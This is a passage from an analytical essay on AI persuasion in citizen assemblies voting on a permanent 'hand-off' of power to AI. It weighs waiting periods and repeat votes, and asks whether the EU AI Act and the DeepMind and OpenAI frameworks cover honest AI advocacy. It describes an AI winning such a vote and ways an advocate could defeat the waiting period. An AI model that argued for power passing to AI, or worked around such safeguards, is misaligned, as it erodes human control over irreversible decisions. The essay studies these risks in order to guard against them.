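A waiting period doesn't require anyone to judge the arguments, and it greatly reduces the AI's lead. The best length is less clear. If the AI's effect had faded at a steady percentage rate from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months, it would have halved about every three and a half months, and about three-quarters would have remained after six weeks. In the American election experiment, only about a third remained by then. The experiments differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but perhaps much of the effect fades early and a small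 part lasts longer. If so, a wait of a few months might achieve most of what a year would.

Time also weakens the effect of good arguments, and members may forget true facts they would have wanted to use. Well-supported changes of mind may last longer, since the effect of GPT-4's debunking of conspiracy theories showed no sign of fading after two months. But conspiracy theories are a different kind of belief, and nobody has compared how long persuasion by true and false claims lasts on a question like succession. Waiting would also be harmful if disaster were close or AI systems were suffering in the meantime.

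An advocate could defeat the purpose of the wait by repeating the case during it, or by saving the strongest arguments for the last day. The organisers could ban official advocacy during that time, but members would still have AI assistants on their phones. As a safeguard, the assembly could vote twice, several months apart, and go ahead with a hand-off only if it passes both votes. In the invented assembly where an AI won 64 votes but support later fell to about 35, the proposal would have failed at the second vote.

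### What current rules cover

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

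Suppose an AI tells assembly members only relevant truths, openly and at great length, and they vote for a hand-off. The ban wouldn't apply, even though they may well have decided differently without the AI, because honest argument isn't a manipulative or deceptive technique. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. A lawyer could argue that so many facts impair people's judgement, but would still have to prove that presenting them was a manipulative technique and that it caused significant harm. Proving harm would mean asking a court to decide whether succession was bad.

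Other EU rules are a little more relevant. The Act classes AI systems designed to influence elections or referendums as high-risk, so duties such as risk management and human oversight will cover them once those provisions apply. These duties don't limit how persuasive a system may be, and a vote within an assembly may not count as a referendum. The EU's regulation on political advertising requires advertisers to identify themselves. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that it doesn't govern chatbots, but they think it would be a better model for regulating them than AI labels.

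Companies have also set their own rules. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a harmful manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework, which describes the abilities that would require extra safeguards for its models. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. A hand-off would surely be high-stakes, but the threshold fits poorly with an AI that argues on its own behalf, because it was written with human misuse in mind and honest persuasion isn't manipulation in the ordinary sense.

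In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, which had treated it as one of the main risks. The company said it would instead handle the problem through its rules on model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Its revised criteria gave weight to whether a harm would be sudden or impossible to undo. The harm from most political persuasion is neither, but persuading people to accept a permanent hand-off to AI could be impossible to undo, so the case for tracking it would be stronger.

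OpenAI's restriction on campaigning comes closest to covering an AI that wins by making many honest arguments, because it can apply even when every claim is true. It would restrict a group that used ChatGPT to campaign for a hand-off, but probably not an assistant that convinced a member while answering their questions. It also doesn't bind anyone who runs another company's model or an open one. Referendum spending limits apply to leaflets whether or not they are true, but neither Article 5 nor the two companies' frameworks similarly limit how much an AI may say.
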